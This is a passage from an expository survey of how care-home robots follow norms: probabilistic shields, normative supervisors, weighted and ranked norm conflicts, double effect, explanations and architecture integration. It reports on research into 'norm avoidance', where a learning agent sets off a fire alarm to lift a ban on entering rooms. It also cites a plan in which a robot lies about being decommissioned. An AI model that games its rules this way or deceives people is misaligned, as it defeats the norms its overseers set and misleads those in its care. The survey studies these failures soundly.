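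Compliance is possible from every state except "late", but it is certain only in "kept". A robot allowed to enter only states that guarantee compliance would never leave the start. A more useful rule is to allow the actions that preserve the best chance of compliance. Here, those actions are going to A first, driving on, and taking the detour.

The example is easy because "kept" and "late" are separate states. Usually the robot's surroundings don't show whether it has complied. A's room looks the same at 15:05 whether the robot first arrived at 14:50 or at 15:02. To track compliance, Kasenberg and Scheutz translate each temporal-logic norm into an automaton whose states record the norm's progress, such as "nothing promised", "promise open" or "promise broken". They combine every state of the world with every state of the automaton, then look for groups of combined states in which the robot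 can remain for ever while satisfying the norm. Finally, they calculate the highest probability of reaching one of those groups and the actions that maintain that probability.

This method can make the model very large. With ten norms and three automaton states for each, the combined model can have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as many states as the original. The method also cannot guide the robot's choice when the best chance of obeying every norm is zero, because it then rates all courses of action equally. In that case, the robot needs a way to choose which norm to break.

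### Shields for learned behaviour

Many robots choose their actions with a policy learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards it receives. Such a policy contains no norms to inspect. A shield is a separate program that checks each action the policy selects and replaces any that are unsafe.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, explain that a classical shield uses the backward calculation to allow, in each state, only the actions that keep the chance of reaching a bad state as low as possible. If the requirement is that nothing bad ever happens, the shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with one that is already safe.

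The difficulty starts when people accept some risk. Suppose the care home tolerates a 10% chance of being late for A. A robot that waits when it is blocked has a 50% chance of being late, which looks too high. But it gets blocked on only one trip in ten, so the overall risk of going to A first and waiting if necessary is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Whether the shield should allow waiting depends on what the policy would have done on the other nine trips, but the shield has information only about the current trip.

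Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can keep every policy within a limit on the probability of reaching a bad state without also interfering with some policies that already meet the limit. In their proof, the agent moves at random to one of two places, and in each it can take a safe action or one that leads to a bad state. With a limit of 50%, a policy may take the bad action in one place but not in both. A shield that allows the bad action in both places lets a policy exceed the limit, but a shield that blocks it in either place interferes with a policy that takes it only there and so is within the limit.

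A common workaround, the δ-shield, blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest one available, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the total risk. Heck and colleagues instead build a shield that starts as the classical shield and adds exceptions as the agent asks for them, keeping an exception only if the whole shield stays within the risk limit. They tested it on four small simulated tasks. The table gives results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety.

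| Shield | Drone delivery, limit 20% | Power management, limit 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% risk, 21% of actions allowed | 0% risk, 77% allowed |
| δ-shield (additive version) | 24% risk, 100% allowed | 48% risk, 100% allowed |
| Built up while running | 16% risk, 54% allowed | 1% risk, 79% allowed |

The δ-shield allowed everything in both tasks and exceeded the limit in both, by a factor of almost 50 in power management. The new shield stayed within the limits and allowed more than the classical one, though only slightly more in power management. It still made over 700 checks a second on a single processor core. It has to be updated only between runs, because updating it during a run can let an unsafe policy through, as the researchers show.

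All these guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are right, but nobody knows exactly how often a laundry trolley blocks a corridor. Several recent papers try to relax this assumption. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each probability with a set of possible values and require safety for all of them. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities while the agent explores and compute the shield from the estimates. They identify the problems of when to recompute the shield and how much risk to accept while the estimates are still poor. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses some data to enlarge the shield's set of safe states and separate data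 to certify it, and uses only the certified version in operation.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one, which seems to contradict the impossibility proof. The two papers probably define a shield differently. For example, if an agent had to declare in advance how it would divide its permitted risk between the two places, the shield could use that division instead of assuming one.

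*ProSh* (2025) does not need a model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on how accurate its learned estimate of risk is. Its theory covers only deterministic environments, so it does not apply to the blocked corridor.

Another approach is to keep a backup plan available. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a state counts as recoverable if a backup controller can very probably bring the system back to a region where it can stay safe. The risks at each step must add up to no more than the total allowed, so a total of 1% over 1,000 steps leaves an average of 0.001% per step. Checking recoverability at every step took up most of the training time.

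The idea suggests a form of look-ahead for N2 that takes little computation. Before each step, the robot checks whether it could still reach A in time by its backup plan, which is to drive straight there after the step. If it set off for B at 14:40, it would fail this check at 14:45, turn round and reach A at exactly 15:00. The robot would keep its promise but waste ten minutes, which a full search of both orders would have saved.

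### Supervisors that apply norms during training

A shield must be able to identify bad states, but when norms are involved, which states are bad depends on context and exceptions. A normative supervisor identifies them by reasoning about the norms. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses such a supervisor during training. The supervisor translates the current state and the norms into the defeasible deontic logic described earlier. A theorem prover then determines whether the agent has broken a norm, and the agent is punished if it has. The agent learns with separate objectives for its task and for avoiding violations, and Neufeld reports that the approach is effective whatever the size of the punishment.

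In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) develops a related design called π-NoCCHIO. Its supervisor weighs arguments for and against applying a norm in the current context, and these arguments can come from stakeholders with different views.

A supervisor of this kind can judge one state at a time, because the robot learns from experience which early steps lead to later violations. If going to B first keeps leading to a punishment at 15:00, the policy gradually learns to avoid B at 14:40. But reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards and punishments. If each step reduces their weight by a tenth, a punishment of 100 that is twenty steps away counts as only about 12. A punishment also discourages a violation without ruling it out, so the robot still needs a shield or a planner that can refuse when a norm must never be broken.

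Alcaraz also identifies the problem of norm avoidance, in which an agent gets around a norm by reaching a state that defeats it. N3 can be avoided this way because its ban on entering lapses when an alarm sounds, so an agent rewarded for fast deliveries could learn to bump into the fire alarm. This is the reverse of letting the son in too early, since here the early act makes a forbidden act permitted.

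Some acts of this kind are acceptable. Asking the son to wait outside, as in the earlier example, also removes the context of N1 but serves the norm's purpose. Alcaraz's test settings vary three things that help distinguish acceptable acts from objectionable ones: whether the agent itself or something else defeats the norm, whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists, and whether a second goal forces the agent through the state that defeats the norm. The robot that sets off the alarm defeats the norm itself, and it could have waited for an answer. If it had been sent to test the alarm, entering the room during the ringing would look less suspicious, though the residents might still object.

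### How much computation this takes

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, study robots whose values are written in temporal logic. They prove that deciding whether any plan satisfies all the values is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Ordinary planning is also PSPACE-complete, so adding norms does not put the problem in a harder complexity class. Checking a finished plan against each value is much easier. A program can do it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the length of the plan and of the formulas.

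In practice, much of the computation in planning is due to the number of objects. Many planners first create a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects it could involve. With 40 items, 30 residents and 30 rooms, the single action "hand this item to this resident in this room" becomes 36,000 actions.

Mantenoglou and colleagues built two programs that add the constraints to the general action and skip the copying. One uses regression to block any action that would break a constraint. The other allows that action but blocks every action after it. The researchers compared both with an earlier program that copies first, using 280 problems from seven domains of a planning competition, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

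| Method | Average preparation time | Actions after preparation | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy first | 4.5 to 6.0 s | About 21,000 | 245 |
| General actions, regression | 0.02 to 0.08 s | 7 | 238 |
| General actions, delayed block | 0.003 s | 8 | 246 |

The new programs prepared the problems far faster, but an existing planner then solved about the same number. On other problems, with hundreds of constraints, copying first worked best. The competition domains include Rubik's cubes and labyrinths, so the figures don't show how long a care-home robot would take. They do suggest that a modest number of norms can be added even when the building is large, and that the search for a plan will take most of the time.

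### Replanning when the context changes

A plan that complies with the norms when the robot makes it can stop complying while the robot carries it out, for example if a visitor walks in just as the robot arrives with the tablets. Jackson and colleagues' system sends the planner updated facts each time it asks for a new plan, but that doesn't settle what should trigger such a request while the robot is still carrying out the old plan.

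Checking a plan takes much less computation than finding one, so the robot can check its plan often and replan only when necessary. It monitors the facts that the norms and its remaining actions depend on, such as whether a visitor is present and how late it is running. When one of these facts changes, the robot checks the remaining steps against the norms and looks for a new plan only if the check fails. The visitor's arrival would then make the robot replan if it was about to name a tablet, but not if it was only bringing water.

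The robot must also carry its history over into the new plan. If the planner receives only the robot's present place and the visible objects, it will allow a trip to B at 14:45, because the promise to A isn't among the facts. Similarly, with "sometime-before", if a resident has called "come in" and the robot replans at the door, the new plan starts without any record of the answer. The programs of Mantenoglou and colleagues keep such records as extra facts, for example that a required condition has already been met. Copying these facts into the starting state of the next plan would preserve them.

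Finally, a change of context can put the robot in violation before it acts. Suppose the home bans robots from the dining room during meals, and lunch begins while the robot is collecting cups there. The ban is an "always" constraint, and the robot's starting state already breaks it, so the planner finds no plan, even for leaving the room. The robot would then stay where it is, which the norm forbids. Whoever writes the norm can prevent this by adding an obligation to leave promptly and applying the ban only after the robot has had time to reach the door.

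## Choosing when every available plan breaks a norm

A planner can fail to find a permitted plan even when its norms are well written. Suppose a care home requires its robot to answer alarms at once and to keep its promises. The robot has promised to visit A by 15:00, but at 14:50 the emergency alarm sounds in B's room at the other end of the building, and the robot doesn't have time to do both. This is a norm conflict, a situation in which no available plan satisfies every norm that applies.

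Grandi and colleagues classify conflicts by their cause. A logical conflict comes from the norms themselves, so no change to the robot or the building would remove it. A physical conflict comes from the robot's physical limits. For example, a robot without arms can't obey a rule to close every door behind it. Designers can look for both kinds before the robot starts work. The conflict over B's alarm depends on the situation at 14:50, so the robot has to deal with it when it arises.

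The robot can refuse and explain why, ask someone, or take the least bad plan and be ready to justify it. It makes sense to consider these options in that order, because the first two leave the decision to people, but neither always works. *Feats without Heroes* (2016), a theoretical article, adds detail to the earlier case of the patient in severe pain. The doctor has said that an early dose of painkiller would do no harm but has not authorised one, and she is away for two hours. The robot can't ask her, and if it refuses, the patient stays in agony. The article adds that an obligation to maintain a state, such as keeping the patient out of extreme distress, can be met in several ways. The robot can comfort her by talking while it tries to find someone with authority.

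### Refusing and giving the reason

When a person's command causes the conflict, the robot can satisfy all its norms by dropping the command. It should then give a reason, which it can draw from the unsatisfiable core that the planner returns. For example, if the resident in the lounge asks the robot to read out her medicine list while her neighbour's family is visiting, the core would contain the goal of reading the list there, the fact that reading it aloud names the medicines, the presence of visitors, and N1.

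Because the core is minimal, dropping any one member removes this particular obstacle, so each member suggests a possible solution. The robot could say, "I can't read it out here because there are visitors, but I can read it to you in your room." The people who wrote N1 should decide whether the resident may waive it for her own medicines.

A single core can leave out other obstacles, as with the washroom where both noise and pictures were banned. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) address a similar problem in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, in explaining why a given plan is impermissible. Suppose a plan has three actions and the second and third are bad. Either bad action is a sufficient reason to reject the plan, but a person told only about the second might remove it and expect the rest to be acceptable. Their program therefore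 also finds the smallest set that includes something from every sufficient reason. Here that set contains both bad actions, so the robot can name both. To do the same when no plan can be found, a planner would have to look for further cores after finding the first.

An explanation is also something the robot says, so the norms apply to it. A robot that tries to obey N1 by saying "I can't read out your heart tablets in front of visitors" breaks it, because the visitors hear about the tablets. The robot has to check an explanation before giving it, as it would any other action.

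### Asking without seeming willing

A robot that asks a clarifying question can imply that it is willing to act once it has the answer, even though asking seems to commit it to nothing. If someone tells a robot to punch the student and it asks whether they mean Alice or Bob, it appears ready to punch one of them. Refusing to punch Alice afterwards doesn't take back the implication that it would punch Bob.

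Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, trace this behaviour to dialogue software that asks for clarification as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before any part of the robot has checked whether the command is acceptable.

They tested the effect on 58 people recruited online in the United States. Everyone first watched a video in which a Pepper robot and a man talked about an experiment running on one of two computers. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. Next, half saw the man ask the robot to "inspect" the computer, and the other half saw him ask it to "knock over" the computer. In both videos, the robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. Everyone then answered the same two questions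 again.

Those who had seen the "knock over" video raised both ratings by about one standard deviation more than the others did. The Bayes factor was 309.6 for people's own view of the act and 331.1 for what they thought the robot believed, meaning that the data were more than 300 times as likely if the two groups differed as if they did not. Earlier experiments in which participants read the dialogue instead of watching it gave similar results.

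The experiment cannot show that the robot's question caused the change. The "knock over" video differed from the other in the man's command as well as the robot's reply, and hearing a colleague give such an order may be enough to make the act seem less wrong. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this and add that repeated exposure to the idea could also have had an effect. A third group that heard the command followed by a refusal would have helped separate the explanations. The ratings also came straight after a ten-second video, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or changes what people do.

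The remedy costs little, so it seems worth adopting on this evidence. In a later paper, Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, make the robot check every reading of an ambiguous command before it replies. It simulates each reading in a copy of its own model of the world and looks for forbidden actions, forbidden states and unmet preconditions. What it says depends on how many readings pass:

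- If none passes, it explains why it cannot carry out any of them.
- If one passes, it states that it assumes this reading and starts to act.
- If several pass, it asks which of those the person meant and leaves out the rest.

Suppose two residents are called Mary, and a visitor asks the robot what medicine Mary takes. Answering about either Mary would break N1, so the robot refuses without asking which one he means. If a nurse asks it to take Mary her lunch and one Mary is fasting before an operation, the robot announces that it will take lunch to the other. The nurse may have meant the Mary who is fasting, in which case the robot would be doing something permissible that nobody asked for. The announcement gives the nurse a chance to correct the robot.

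Jackson and Williams report that an experiment supported the remedy, both for people's impression of the robot and for their own view of the norm. They also cite research in which people found robots that enforced a norm impolitely too harsh or less likeable. A refusal therefore has to be clear about the norm without scolding the person who asked.

### Acting and being ready to justify it

Neither refusing nor asking helps with B's alarm if no staff member responds in time. The robot then has to break one norm, and the person it lets down may reasonably want to know why.

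When every available plan breaks a norm, the 2015 action-selection system by Scheutz and colleagues consults an ethical reasoner. Because people blame whoever violates a norm, the system also keeps a trace, for later justification, of the robot's actions and any resulting states that might have violated norms.

In the alarm case, a useful trace would record that the alarm sounded at 14:50, that the promise to A was still open, that the robot could not reach both rooms in time, and that it went to B. The trace needs to include the rejected option as well as the chosen one, because a record of the robot's movements alone would show that it was late for A but not that being on time would have meant ignoring an alarm. The system detects only some violations, so the robot will be unprepared to justify the ones it misses.

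An ethical reasoner still needs a method for deciding which violation is the least bad.

### Minimising weighted violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz developed such a method for the case in which no policy has any chance of obeying every norm. (A policy is a rule that gives the robot an action for each situation.) They write each norm as a pair:

```
norm = (w, φ)
```

Here φ is a formula in temporal logic and w is a positive weight for how much the norm matters. The robot may suspend a norm for a step, but it pays w each time. The method works as follows:

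1. Translate each formula into an automaton that tracks the norm's progress, as before.
2. At every step, let the robot choose "keep" or "suspend" for each norm, alongside its ordinary action. If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the new state as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it was, as though the step had not happened.
3. Combine the Markov decision process with all the automata.
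4. Find the groups of combined states in which the robot can remain for ever and satisfy its norms, apart from the steps it suspends. Calculate the lowest expected cost of staying in each group.
5. Work backwards from those groups to find the cheapest action in every other state.

The total that the robot minimises is the violation cost:

```
violation cost = Σt  γ^t · (weights of the norms suspended at step t)
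```

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count for less. Without discounting, any plan that suspended a norm forever would have an infinite penalty, and the robot could not compare such plans.

Penalizing every step at which a norm is suspended makes sense for N2. Under the "until" formula for a promise, the robot has to suspend the norm at each step from the deadline until it arrives. If a step lasts a minute, the penalty for being ten minutes late is about ten times the penalty for being one minute late, so a robot that has missed the deadline still has a reason to hurry.

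The robot chooses whether to "keep" or "suspend" a norm before it observes the outcome of its action, which may be unlucky. If someone is injured while the norm against injuries is marked "keep", the automaton enters a state from which the norm can never be satisfied. To avoid this, the robot reconsiders its past choices after every step and picks the interpretation with the lowest penalty that fits what happened. It can then count the injury as a suspension with a high penalty and go on protecting people.

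#### The vacuum-cleaning robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz demonstrated the method with a simulated vacuum cleaner in two rooms. A simulated person moves between the rooms with probability 0.125 at each step and, in most scenarios, also makes messes. The robot has up to four norms: keep all rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), do not let people be injured (40,000), and do not talk to people while they are speaking (5). The discount factor is 0.99.

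When the robot has only the cleaning norm, it can't satisfy that norm completely, because the person keeps making messes and the robot's battery runs down. The robot occasionally suspends the norm to recharge, since it would have to suspend the norm permanently if its battery went flat. In the other three scenarios, the robot must choose between norms.

| Scenario | Costs | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
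| A puddle that would damage the robot and dries up in three steps | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Waits |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn the person | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuums and is damaged |
| Broken glass, and the person is on the phone | Warn and leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupts the call |

The 2.97 is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, the discounted cost of three steps with a dirty floor. The 5,001 is 1 for the dirty floor plus 40,000 × 0.125 for the chance that the person walks in.

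In the last scenario, the robot never removes the glass. Its plan has a total penalty of 103.96. The interruption accounts for 3.96, because the person is still on the phone with a probability of 0.8 when the robot arrives. The other 100 is the penalty for leaving the room dirty forever, 1 / (1 − 0.99), where 0.99 is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.999, that penalty would be 1,000 and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. The discount factor makes later wrongs count for less, and the researchers themselves call it debatable whether they should.

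The demonstration shows that the program makes the choices its weights imply, and those choices look reasonable. It doesn't test whether people agree with the weights, which the researchers set themselves.

#### Computational cost

The time and memory the method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. Ten norms with three automaton states each can multiply the number of states by 59,049. Choosing "keep" or "suspend" for each norm also turns every ordinary action into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combined actions. Together, these two increases make the model up to about 60 million times as large.

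The robot does most of this work once, before it starts to act, but even a modest rulebook would require too much computation. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using heuristics to pick out the norms that are likely to matter. In a care home, the robot could use each norm's context to rule out some of them. For example, N1 can't affect a trip during which the robot has nothing to say. The method also assumes that the robot knows every probability in the model and can see what state it is in.

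### Weights or a strict ranking

The main alternative to weights is a strict ranking, also called a lexicographic ordering. The robot compares plans by the most important norm first and considers the next norm only to break ties.

Suppose the penalty is 20 for missing a real alarm and 1 for breaking the promise to A. If the robot goes to B, it is certain to break the promise, so its penalty is 1. If it goes to A, its expected penalty is 20 times the probability that the alarm is real.

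| Chance that the alarm is real | Expected cost of going to A | Cost of going to B | Weights favour | Ranking favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 1 | B | B |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | Either | B |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 1 | A | B |

At 0.3, both methods send the robot to B. At 0.02, weighting sends it to A, but ranking still sends it to B because avoiding any chance of missing a real alarm takes priority over keeping the promise.

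If B's alarm is real once in 50 times, a robot that follows the weights will ignore it every time and, on average, miss one real emergency for every 50 alarms. Many people would find that unacceptable, but they may be objecting to the penalty of 20 for missing a real alarm rather than to the use of weights. If the penalty were 100, going to A would carry an expected penalty of 2, and the robot would go to B instead.

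With a ranking, nobody has to choose that number, but the robot ignores the lower norms almost entirely once outcomes are uncertain. Two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk of breaking the top norm, so the robot seldom considers the second. If avoiding injury ranked first, the robot would stay in its charging dock, because every trip down the corridor carries a small risk of injuring someone.

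Weights have the opposite fault, since many minor violations can outweigh a grave one. If answering the alarm meant breaking promises to 21 residents, the robot would ignore B even if it were certain the alarm was real. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe a combination that would prevent this, with norms sorted into ranked classes and weights used only within each class. Their program uses only weights, and they leave lexicographic ordering to future work.

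#### Ranking when outcomes are certain

A ranking of norms works better when the planner treats every action as having one known outcome, because plans then often tie on the top norm. Grandi and colleagues use a ranking to decide which norms to give up, since giving up as few as possible isn't enough. If a robot can either avoid killing someone or avoid leaving a door open, each choice gives up one norm. With the norm against killing ranked higher, the robot leaves the door open.

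In one example, a hospital robot carrying blood finds people in its way. It can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near an operating theatre. The top value is never to do anything dangerous, and the second is never to annoy anyone. People can adjust where the robot's own goal, to arrive without delay, falls in this ranking.

When its goal has the lowest priority, the robot asks. If the blood is for an operation in progress and someone ranks the goal above avoiding annoyance, the robot sounds the horn instead. Near the theatre, it asks even when the delivery is urgent, because the goal still ranks below avoiding danger. The researchers recommend never giving the goal the highest priority.

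This ranking also makes explanations short. Whenever one plan beats another, the reason is a single value or a set of values at one level, so the robot can say, "I didn't use the horn because we were near the theatre." With weights, the robot may have to cite the sum of several small penalties to explain its choice accurately. However, the framework handles all-or-nothing values better than values a plan can satisfy by degree. Being two minutes late would count the same as being an hour late unless the author wrote separate values for them.

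#### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents that have to follow ranked norms. It contains 98 small grid worlds modelled on the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. The agent can move, wait, pull levers and push people. It receives a reward for reaching a goal square, and the benchmark scores its moral behaviour separately.

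Each world has a "morality chain", a list of norms in which no two have the same rank. The benchmark turns the ranking into weights from the bottom up:

```
lowest norm:      w = 1
each norm above:  w = (sum of all weights below it + 1) / β
```

β is the smallest difference in compliance that should matter. With β = 0.01, the weights are 1, 200, 20,200 and so on, growing about a hundredfold with each rank. An improvement of 0.01 on one norm then outweighs perfect compliance with everything below it.

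In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing, three if the agent diverts it, and one if the agent pushes a bystander onto the track. Diverting the trolley scores highest if the norm against harming someone personally ranks above the norm to minimise deaths. If the order is reversed, pushing the bystander scores highest.

The formula also gives a compromise for B's alarm. With weights of 200 and 1, going to A at a probability of 0.02 has an expected penalty of 4, compared with 1 for breaking the promise, so the robot goes to B, as it would under a strict ranking. If the probability is below 0.005, the robot keeps its promise and goes to A, so a negligible risk no longer overrides everything else.

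Rosen and colleagues report that existing safe reinforcement-learning methods, which train an agent to earn reward while keeping penalties for unsafe behaviour within limits, showed key limitations in these worlds. The benchmark's designer supplies both the norms and their order of priority, but in a care home the hard part is often recognising which norms apply, so performance on trolley problems is only indirect evidence of how a robot would act there.

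### Tests of a whole plan

Weights and rankings compare plans. Another family of methods tests whether a single plan is morally permissible. Krarup and colleagues give every action and every fact in the planning domain a number that is negative if it is bad and positive if it is good. They then define three tests:

- **No bad action.** The plan contains no action with a negative value.
- **No caused harm.** No bad fact that is true at the end of the plan is an effect of one of its actions.
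- **Best outcome.** The values of the facts at the end add up to at least as much as in any other state the robot could reach.

Double effect is a fourth test, for acts with both good and bad effects. It permits harm as a side effect but not as a means. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) states its conditions. The act must not be forbidden in itself, and its benefits must exceed its harms by more than a set amount. The agent must intend only the good effects and must not use the bad effects to bring them about. It must also prefer not to be in a situation where it has to act this way.

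Suppose the robot is sitting with A when B falls in the next room. It could leave A, which upsets her, to help B. It could frighten A into pressing her call button, so that a nurse comes and finds B. Or it could stay with A. If frightening someone is a bad action and leaving is a neutral one, the tests give these results.

| Test | Leave A and help B | Frighten A to bring a nurse | Stay with A |
|---|---|---|---|
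| No bad action | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| No caused harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Best outcome | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Does not apply |

Double effect permits leaving A and forbids frightening her, as most people probably would. The "no caused harm" test makes the robot sit still while B lies on the floor, because the robot did not cause B's fall. "Best outcome" treats leaving A and frightening her alike, since A ends up upset and B gets help in both cases.

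Govindarajulu and Bringsjord separate means from side effects by removing from the description everything that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm, then checking whether the good effect still follows. The robot still reaches B without A, so upsetting A by leaving is a side effect. Frightening A is a means, because nobody presses the button without her.

They concede that the definition is imperfect when the harm and the benefit involve the same object. This would happen often in a care home. If lifting B off the floor hurts her arm, removing B from the description also removes the benefit, so the test wrongly classifies her pain as a means of helping her.

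Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend the doctrine of double effect partly by citing studies in which people's choices in such dilemmas followed it. They also cite an experiment in which people judged these dilemmas differently when the agent was a robot, so the doctrine may not describe what people want from a machine, even if it describes how they judge each other.

#### Can people understand the principle?

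When a robot justifies its choice by such a principle, people need to be able to understand the justification. Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, excluding those who finished implausibly quickly or slowly. Each participant read a robot's judgement of the trolley problem, explained using one of the three tests in the first list. Participants then predicted how the robot would judge a different case, in which someone could stop the trolley by pushing a man off a bridge.

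People who had read the "best outcome" explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than did people who had read either of the other explanations. They had evidently learned the principle and applied it to a new case. Half the explanations also covered the alternative action, but this made no statistically significant difference. The study measured whether people could predict the robot, but it did not measure whether they would forgive it.

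Comparing a plan with an alternative can also show that the robot didn't have to break a norm. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a care robot whose goal is to get an old man to exercise. The robot can either beg him or lie that it will be decommissioned if he stays unhealthy. A person who reviews the lying plan can ask why the robot didn't beg. The planner then has to produce a plan that includes begging, and the program reports that the lying plan is impermissible because lying is bad, while the begging plan is permissible.

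#### Values without a context

The numerical values used by Krarup and colleagues do not depend on context. Naming a medicine has the same value whether the resident is alone or with visitors, so the "no bad action" test has the same fault as a list of forbidden actions. The person assigning the values can get round this by giving a value to a more specific fact, such as "a visitor knows what the resident takes", or by splitting the action into versions with and without a visitor.

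Two of the tests also consider only the final state. A plan that leaves a resident shivering in the garden for an hour and then warms her up passes "no caused harm", because the harm is gone by the end. Temporal logic avoids this problem because its formulas cover every step. Kasenberg and Scheutz use it in their method, as do Grandi and colleagues. The importance of a norm can also depend on context. *Feats without Heroes* gives each norm an explicit context and suggests that this would let a robot weigh competing obligations differently in different situations, so that relieving agony could outweigh the rule about authorisation.

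### Duties that follow a violation

If the robot goes to B, it still has duties to A. It ought to tell her that it will be late, and it ought to come as soon as it can. Philosophers call such duties contrary-to-duty obligations, and they are the subject of Chisholm's puzzle.

A planner that treats N2 as a hard constraint never acts on these duties, because it rejects every plan in which they apply. Softening the norm to "arrive on time or tell A that you will be late" would make a late visit with a message as good as a punctual one, so the robot could be late whenever punctuality is inconvenient.

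It is better to keep two norms, each with its own weight:

```
always (promise → (not due until arrive))
always (late → told)
```

In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, a robot that suspends the first norm is still late, so the second norm applies and gives it a reason to send a message. Sending the message doesn't remove the penalty for being late.

If "late" becomes true only at 15:00, A doesn't learn of the delay until she has already been waiting. The robot can predict at 14:50, when it sets off for B, that it will miss the deadline. A more useful context is therefore "cannot arrive in time", which the robot can detect by look-ahead.

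In some logics, an obligation includes the condition under which it applies. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use an operator that links an obligation to a situation, and they say it avoids the standard contradictions that a plain "ought" produces. "The robot ought to be on time" and "given that the robot is late, it ought to say so" can then both hold without implying that the robot ought to be late.

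### Conflicts the robot made itself

B's alarm was nobody's fault, but the robot causes some conflicts itself. In the earlier example, it promised to reach A by 15:00 and then agreed to reach B by 14:55, although it couldn't do both. After that, every plan available to it broke a norm.

The robot should choose the lesser wrong however the conflict arose, because choosing the worse plan as a penance would leave A and B no better off. But this justifies only that choice, not the second promise, which the robot could have declined to make. If the conflict fully excused the robot, it could escape a burdensome duty by taking on an incompatible one with a higher weight and then dropping the first without blame.

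Planning far enough ahead prevents some of these conflicts. If making a promise is an action in the model, Kasenberg and Scheutz's method counts the expected penalty for a future conflict against the promise that would create it, although discounting gives distant conflicts less weight. A robot that replans after each event, taking its existing promises as given, lacks this protection.

The last condition of double effect comes closest to addressing the issue because it requires the harmful act to be unavoidable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave it out of their formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about how things might have been. Even the full condition concerns whether the agent would rather be in a different situation, not how it got into this one, so a robot could regret a clash between its promises that it had caused itself.

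A record like the one in the 2015 system could help to answer that question. A program could work back through the record, run the planner from each earlier state, and find the last moment at which some plan still satisfied every norm. For the two promises, that moment is just before the robot said yes to B, so it should tell A, "I agreed to another visit without checking that I could still keep my promise to you." For the alarm, that moment is just before it sounded, when the robot had no reason to expect it. Almost any conflict looks avoidable in hindsight, so the program has to plan using only what the robot knew at the time.

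## Applying norms when actions come from separate software components

The planners described so far work from a fixed list of actions. Many robots don't have one, because their speech, arm, base and camera programs each supply their own actions and can start or stop at any time. A program may crash, and Scheutz mentions that robots typically have a mechanism that detects the crash and tries to restart the program. A technician may also install a new program partway through the day.

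A prewritten list of the robot's actions soon becomes wrong. If it includes an action the robot has lost, plans that use that action fail. If it leaves out an action the robot has gained, the planner cannot use that action or check it against the norms.

### How DIARC keeps the planner up to date

Jackson and colleagues generate the list automatically. Their robot uses DIARC (Distributed, Integrated, Affect, Reflection, Cognition), an architecture for robots that take spoken commands. DIARC runs on ADE (Agent Development Environment), which is middleware, meaning software that connects components and carries messages between them. The process has five steps:

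1. Every component advertises its actions. Its author can add preconditions and effects to each one, but doesn't have to.
2. A central registry notifies the goal manager whenever a component joins or leaves. The goal manager then adds the component's actions to the planning domain or removes them.
3. Just before it requests a plan, the goal manager queries the "consultants", components that store knowledge about things such as visible objects and people. It sends the planner the objects they currently list and any new properties they can recognise, such as a colour the vision consultant has just learned.
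4. It adds the current context label from the place recogniser.
5. It sends the goal and waits for a plan or an unsatisfiable core. The result stays available until the next request, so the dialogue components can read it several times without replanning.

An advertised action might look like this:

```
grasp(x)
  precondition:  near(x)        optional, from the component's author
  effects:       did-grasp(x)   added automatically
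                 holding(x)     optional, from the component's author
```

The list of actions changes as soon as a component joins or leaves, but the facts are only as recent as the last planning request, so they may be out of date once the robot starts to move.

Jackson and colleagues leave it to future work to turn each plan into a script that DIARC can run, with each action sent to the component responsible for it. They also don't describe any component joining or leaving during their trial. The trial shows that the planner can work from advertised actions, but it could not have revealed failures during execution.

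### What can go wrong between components

#### An effect that nobody declared

Suppose the care home uses the version of N1 that applies to states, under which no visitor may learn what medicine a resident takes. The speech program's developer has declared that everyone in the room learns whatever the robot says. A technician then installs a screen program with the action "show prescription" and declares no effects for it. The planner receives only the automatic fact "did-show-prescription".

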